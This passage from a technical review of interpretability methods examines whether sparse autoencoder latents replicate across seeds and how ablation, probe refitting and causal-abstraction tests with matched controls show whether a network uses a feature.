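Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs with 512 latents on 128-dimensional activations from networks that solve physics equations. The average matched cosine between seeds was 0.33 to 0.37, with 1–2% of latents above 0.7, and they concluded that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. However, the typical best cosine for 512 random directions in 128 dimensions is already about 0.26. The activations also depend on only two inputs, position and time, so they probably have far fewer than 128 effective dimensions, which would raise the chance level further. The agreement may therefore be little better than chance, in which case there is no evidence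 that either decomposition is valid.

The best way to estimate the chance level is to run the whole procedure on data without features. Li (2026) did this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* for two vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. Li trained some SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations, and others with decoder directions frozen at random values, then matched latents from ordinary SAEs to latents in these controls. It would also be useful to match two noise-trained SAEs with each other, to show how much agreement the training method produces by itself.

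### What a cosine of 0.7 leaves out

Li scored the controls by their effect on the encoder's output rather than by cosine. He removed a latent's contribution from the activations, separately removed its match's contribution, and compared the two resulting changes. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the original latent's effect. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. None of the 3,200 pairs with a frozen random decoder passed in any setting, and only one of the 5,120 pairs with a noise-trained SAE did.

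No pair passed unless its decoder and encoder cosines both exceeded 0.7, but many pairs above 0.7 failed, including 208 of 512 in one setting. Comparing the two contributions at the layer itself helps to explain this. Their relative squared difference is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' activation values across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $c=0.7$, the difference cannot fall below 51%, even if the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens. Getting it down to 25% requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. The customary threshold therefore identifies related directions, which need not be interchangeable.

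### How many latents return

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if the Hungarian algorithm matched it to the same partner using the encoder weights and using the decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

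Comparing an SAE against more runs only slowly increased the share of its latents that had a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap between runs fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 so that they could measure each latent's stability separately. They took one SAE as the anchor and defined the reappearance rate of each of its latents as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The rates averaged about 75%, and relatively few latents had intermediate rates.

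Training many runs takes a lot of compute. In its main experiments, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labels a latent stable if it has a match in both of two other runs. A latent that returns in 70% of runs would get that label about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so labels from three seeds are noisy for latents with intermediate return rates.

The design of the SAE also has a large effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs with 16,384 latents each:

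| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most reproducible design also had the worst reconstruction, so a dictionary with a higher share of stable latents isn't necessarily better. In the TopK design, longer training did not eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

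### Stable and unstable latents

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones from the reconstruction. The unstable group had more activations in total, yet removing it lowered explained variance and harmed GPT-2's predictions far less than removing the stable group did. Unstable latents also tended to fire more weakly, and removing four times as many does not correct for that.

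The automatic descriptions of stable and unstable latents also differed. Among latents whose descriptions predicted their activity well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar constructions. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups using only the descriptions, with 88% accuracy on 100 test cases. These differences do not show that unstable latents are false, because a latent for a word fragment can still correctly describe something the network represents.

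### When sparse coding has a single answer

Runs with different seeds can learn different features because training settles in different local optima or because the data are consistent with more than one dictionary. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing when a sparse dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it up to the order and scale of its directions.

Suppose every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most $k$ dictionary directions. If the dictionary is known, the code for each activation is unique when every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. If an activation had two different codes, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which independence rules out. Since $d$ dimensions hold at most $d$ independent directions, this guarantee requires $k\le d/2$. An L0 of 64 in GPT-2's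 768 dimensions is well within that limit. The physics SAEs exceeded it, with between 77 and 141 active latents in 128 dimensions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Recovering an unknown dictionary also requires activations that combine its directions in varied ways. Activations that use the same $k$ directions lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace. When two of these subspaces share just one direction, they intersect in a line, which identifies that direction. In 2006, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein used this kind of argument to prove that the dictionary is unique, assuming several examples of every possible set of $k$ directions. With 16,384 latents and 32 active, there are about $2^{330}$ such sets. Later proofs need far fewer, but each feature must still occur in enough different combinations to separate it from the others.

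Correlated features may never provide that variety. If two features always occur together with varying strengths, the data determine only the plane that contains them. Any two directions in that plane fit the data equally well if every observed activation is a sum of non-negative multiples of the two.

Hierarchical features can cause a worse problem, because training may favour the wrong dictionary. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "animal" and "bird", and suppose every bird token has the activation $a+b$. The true dictionary uses two latents for a bird, with a total activity of 2. A dictionary with $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ uses one latent, with an activity of 1.41. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, but the second has the lower L1 penalty whatever the seed. Its "bird" latent would return in run after run, while its "animal" latent would be inactive on birds. The false bird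 direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the true one, so even a comparison with the true dictionary would count it as a match.

Even when a unique solution exists in theory, training may not find it, as happened with three of the four SAE designs on the artificial data described earlier. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE's loss.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

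Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents from different seeds are often different bases for the same region of activation space. Sets of unstable latents had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills) of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The leading dimensions of one seed's unstable set also captured another seed's unstable set almost as well as the second seed's own leading dimensions did.

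This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a region of 450 to 500 dimensions is still most of the space, and random directions with the same covariance as the activations would also share their leading dimensions between runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE did almost as well on another SAE, which is better evidence that unstable latents occupy a distinctive region.

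In an artificial test, the researchers built activations in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness condition fails. As expected, SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly in every run, while the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25%.

Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain that rate. If each SAE had learned 20 random directions in the plane, a given direction would have a match above 0.7 in 99.7% of runs. The SAEs must therefore have learned fewer latents there, or latents that lay partly outside the plane. The researchers also subtracted the well-recovered features from selected activations and clustered what remained, which brought them closer to the 20 true directions than the SAE had come. The data therefore contained information about these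 features that the SAE did not capture.

Li tested the shared-region idea more directly. If an unmatched latent is another SAE's content in a different basis, some combination of that SAE's latents should reproduce its effect. He fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to each latent's contribution. In each setting, 544 to 2,048 pairs fell below the 0.7 threshold, and at most 11 of their weighted sums passed his output test. A weighted sum may be too simple to translate between two non-linear encoders, but this result gives little support to the view that unmatched latents are usually the same content in a different basis.

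### Adding a penalty on the weights

If sparsity alone leaves several solutions, another constraint might select one. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with a penalty on the squared weights. Because they fixed the length of the decoder directions, the penalty in effect applied only to the encoder. Across three seeds, the penalty raised the share of surviving latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict definition from under 2% to about 35%.

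The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary. At an L0 of 40, only 1,699 latents survived, compared with 16,384 without it. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. In a sample of 300 surviving latents, 115 received no valid description, whereas all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE received one.

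Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more, which makes this explanation plausible. The starting point of under 2% is also far below the 42% on Pythia-160M, so the penalty may partly compensate for an unusually unstable training recipe.

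Pooling latents from several runs makes it possible to select reproducible ones without shrinking the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicate latents from different seeds, built a new SAE of the usual size from the most reproducible latents, and tuned it briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and far fewer of its latents were unstable.

### Errors in both directions

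Perfect replication can come entirely from the method. Principal component analysis returns the same directions, apart from their signs, every time it runs on the same activations, but this doesn't prove that each component is a feature. Starting from the same random seed can also make results replicate. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, began from the same seed. Other researchers had matched latents across neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably depended on the shared seed.

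Both large seed studies also trained every SAE on the same text in the same order, so a latent that reflects a peculiarity of that text could return in every run. Training the second SAE on different documents would test for this.

Training SAEs on an untrained network tests whether the text and architecture are enough to produce stable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds, although many latents still had high autointerp scores. Replication thus distinguished the trained network from the random one where autointerp could not, which supports the claim that training created much of the stable structure. The result does not establish this for any individual latent, since a stable latent for the word "firm" may only reflect the network's input embeddings.

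Failure to replicate is also ambiguous. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. They picked this example for its high score, so it is weak evidence about unmatched latents in general, but an SAE of limited size can easily leave out a pattern this rare. A researcher can look for the pattern in the second SAE by testing whether a few latents together predict when the original fires. If they do, the second SAE has also captured the pattern, but not as a single direction.

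## Whether a feature that passes has the effect its name implies

Association cannot establish the fifth of the five claims, that the network uses the feature. If someone replaced every layer of a language model after the tenth with random weights, the activations at layer 10 would stay the same, and so would every probe accuracy, code length, knockoff statistic and replication rate computed from them. But the output would no longer reflect anything the model had learned to do with a feature at that layer. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers need a consequence test, an independent check of an effect that should follow if the interpretation is right. The usual test for a latent is to remove it and see whether the model gets worse at whatever the latent is supposed to represent.

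### Properties that a network encodes without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on a network trained on this set still predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on equally many ordinary sentences. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When an ordinary network of the same design started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

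In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT then predicted words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, projected the probe's directions out of the activations, and repeated this with new probes until one could do little better than guess the most common label, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

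Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Removing information about parts of speech (in 12 coarse categories) required removing 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 90%. Probes could also detect the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information left word prediction at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, although with so few properties only a correlation near 0.9 would have been statistically significant.

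The phrase result depended on the task. In that experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. A property can therefore seem unused because the chosen task hardly requires it.

### Enriched latents and their effects

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a latent associated with a concept also has the matching effect. The experimenters trained one SAE on each of four layers, two in Pythia-160M (4 and 8) and two in Pythia-410M (8 and 16). Each SAE had eight times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with an L0 of 32 and an explained variance of 93–99%. They split 1,200 text sequences into three parts, using 60% to train the SAE, 20% to assign a concept to each latent and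 20% to test the latent's effect. The parts came from different articles, so an association that held only in the second part would not improve a latent's result in the third.

The concepts were specific next tokens. For a latent and a token $C$, enrichment is

$$\frac{P(C\text{ comes next}\mid\text{latent fires})}{P(C\text{ comes next})}$$

If a token makes up 0.1% of the text but 5% of the tokens that follow when the latent fires, the enrichment is 50. Each latent was matched to its most enriched token, and passed this first test if that token's enrichment was above 4.

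The experimenters also ran the test on four null features in each setting: a random direction, the direction of the most enriched latent with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a latent that almost never fired. All 16 failed, with enrichments of at most 1.2. The experimenters acknowledge that this is weak evidence for the test, and the first three nulls may have been unable to pass. They had no threshold and counted as firing wherever the activation had a positive component along their direction. A feature that fires on a share $p$ of tokens cannot have an enrichment above $1/p$, so if these nulls fired on about half of all tokens, their enrichment could not exceed about 2, which is too low to pass.

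Between 605 and 1,453 latents per setting passed, and the experimenters took the 150 most enriched from each. To test a latent, they subtracted its contribution from the activations and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. The specificity score is

$$S_f=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}\left[\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the average rise in loss where the concept token comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the average rise elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A latent counted as supported if $S_f$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. For example, if the loss rises by 0.30 on the concept and 0.02 elsewhere with a standard error of 0.10, the score is 2.8 and the latent passes. With a rarer concept, the standard error might be 0.20, and the same effect would score 1.4 and fail.

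Removing any active latent may change predictions, so the experimenters matched each latent with three controls from the same SAE. The controls had similar firing rates and activation strengths but different concepts, and the experimenters scored them on the original latent's concept. Of the 600 latents, 191 had concepts that were too rare in the third part of the text, and four had no suitable control.

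Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405 latents and 0.5% of the matched controls. The difference was 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 points that allows for several latents sharing a concept. The control rate is low partly because it uses the majority verdict of three controls. The first control alone passed 2% of the time, close to the 2.5% expected by chance. If the 191 untestable latents count as failures, the supported share falls to 31%.

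Enrichment therefore helps predict a latent's effect, but more than half of the strongly enriched latents did not show the expected one. The experimenters had fixed their main analysis in advance, but revised it after a first run in which ablation supported the expected effect for 46% of latents and 7% of controls. The revised analysis gave similar results, which suggests that the contrast between latents and controls does not depend on the revisions. These results apply only to latents named after a next token. A latent for legal language, for example, would need a different outcome measure.

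### What the ablation test can detect

A test that finds no effect is informative only if it would have detected a real effect. As positive controls, the experimenters used the gradient of the concept token's logit (the model's score for that token before conversion to probabilities) with respect to the activation. Removing the activation's component along this direction should harm predictions of the concept more than other predictions. The experimenters accepted the positive controls in a setting if fewer than 10% of them had the opposite effect.

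| Setting | Latents supported | Matched controls supported | Gradient directions detected | Gradient directions with the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The controls validated the test only in the two Pythia-160M settings, where it detected 90% of the gradient directions and supported 40% of the latents. The 90% probably overestimates the test's sensitivity to latents, because the experimenters used the same score to accept the controls and to count detections. Gradient directions are also chosen for their strong local effect on the concept, so the test may miss weaker effects more often.

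At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, the test supported 42% of the latents but only 7% of the gradient directions. The test can evidently detect effects at that layer, so the gradient was probably a poor positive control. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while ablation removes a whole component.

The experimenters also tried the reverse intervention, which activates a latent where it is normally inactive and checks whether the model gets better at predicting the concept. Of the 405 latents, 65% passed this test, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test, and 70% passed at least one of the two. The activation test had no matched controls, so some latents may have passed because of effects that unrelated latents would also have. Even so, the disagreement between the tests means that a failed ablation does not prove that a latent is noise.

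### Refitting the probe after ablation

Researchers often test a probe by projecting out its unit-length direction $\hat w$, which replaces each activation $h$ with $h-(h\cdot\hat w)\hat w$. They take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property the probe detects, and no loss as evidence that it does not. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether the projection removes the property by training a new probe on the altered activations.

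He used five small architectures, each with four layers and 128-dimensional activations. They learned three tasks that require keeping track of a state: whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), the running product of a series of permutations, and how deeply brackets are nested. Four seeds for each combination of architecture and task made 60 trained cases. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0, was within 0.02 of the original.

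Jiang explains this with a layer that stores a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$. If the probe uses the first coordinate, projecting out that coordinate leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can still read the property from the second. The network then fails if later layers read the first coordinate, and is unaffected if they read the second. The property is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

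A large loss of accuracy after ablating a direction shows that the network depends on it, provided that ablating comparable directions does much less damage. Ablating random directions with about the same variance as the probe's never removed more than 0.4% of the accuracy above chance. Ablating a single direction can therefore support the fifth claim for that direction, but it cannot test whether the network could work without the property.

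To test that, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection and compared the result with removing equally large random subspaces. For parity and permutations, he reports that removing one direction had cost at most 4.9% of the accuracy. Removing the larger subspaces cost 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while random subspaces cost at most 3.9%. (An appendix gives losses of 19% and 32% for single directions in two parity models, so the size of the single-direction effect is less certain than the refitting result.)

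The larger pretrained models gave similar results on parity after fine-tuning. Removing up to 256 of 768 dimensions reduced accuracy above chance by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces. But the procedure reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 runs across parity and brackets, so probes could usually still partly decode the property. The random subspaces also had the same number of dimensions as the targeted ones, but not necessarily the same variance.

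Even complete removal only prevents linear probes from recovering the information. In one small Mamba model, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the model still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information, or information from elsewhere in the network.

The effect of an ablation also depends on the layer. When Jiang ablated one direction at every layer of Pythia-160M on the bracket task, the largest loss was at layer 7, although the probe was most accurate at layer 11. A researcher who tests only the layer with the best probe could miss the layer where ablation has the largest effect.

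### Redundant features

Ablation can also miss a feature because the network has a substitute for it, as in the earlier example of two nodes that both copy the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions.

Suppose two latents fire before the word "Paris", and either one is enough for later layers to predict it. Each latent then fails the ablation test, although removing both raises the loss. Activating either latent where both are inactive would raise the probability of "Paris", so both could pass the activation test. Redundancy may therefore explain some of the 100 latents that passed only the activation test.

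Ablating groups of similar latents can reveal this, but ablating larger groups also removes more unrelated information. The right comparison is ablating the same number of unrelated latents with similar activity.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

Interventions can also give false positives if researchers have too much freedom in choosing what to change. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. They learn an invertible map $\phi$ from activations to new coordinates and assign some of these coordinates to a variable. They replace those coordinates with their values from another input, map the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of outputs that match the algorithm's predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

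*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map $\phi$ can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that there are countably many inputs, that each input has its own activation at every layer, and that at every layer, each output can be reached from some activation. The network must also have enough neurons in the right order for the algorithm's steps. Roughly, if all inputs remain distinguishable, a sufficiently flexible map can rearrange the activations so that each replacement leads to the required output.

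They tested this on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The map had in effect learned the task itself, much as a large probe can memorise random labels. With linear maps, accuracy on Pythia-410M came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

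Interventions therefore need the same comparison with untrained networks as probes do, and the map must be retrained for each network. The problem is smaller for an SAE latent if the researcher fixed its direction and concept using separate text, because neither can then be fitted to the intervention.

### What an intervention needs

A change in output is weak evidence unless matched controls produce a smaller change. The controls should have similar firing rates, strengths and variance, involve the same number of directions, and be tested on the same concept and outcome. SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting vectors scored about as well on causal editing as fully trained ones, so without this comparison, even a specific change is not evidence for a learned direction.

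If the intervention has no effect, positive controls show whether the test could have detected one. The controls should have effects about as large as the one the researcher expects, and the effects of gradient directions may not be that size. If the researcher claims that a network doesn't need a property, a newly trained probe should also fail to detect it after the intervention.

The outcome has to be specific to the concept. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes an early version of its own test that did not meet this requirement. The test checked whether a map between two language models was correct by making corresponding changes in both and correlating the changes in output. The early version overwrote the activations at every position with one average vector, which pushed both models towards the same common words. A meaningless control then scored 0.70, while the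 genuine map scored 0.39. The revised test fixed this by changing one position at a time and comparing outputs across different changes.

Effects also vary from input to input. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact causal effects for the connections in GPT-2 small and found large differences between sentences of the same kind. An effect also depends on whether the activation is replaced with zero, an average or its value from another input. Méloux et al. recommend resampling the inputs and repeating the analysis to see how much the result changes. For latents selected with FDR control, this means computing a confidence interval for each latent's effect, because the FDR applies only to the associations.
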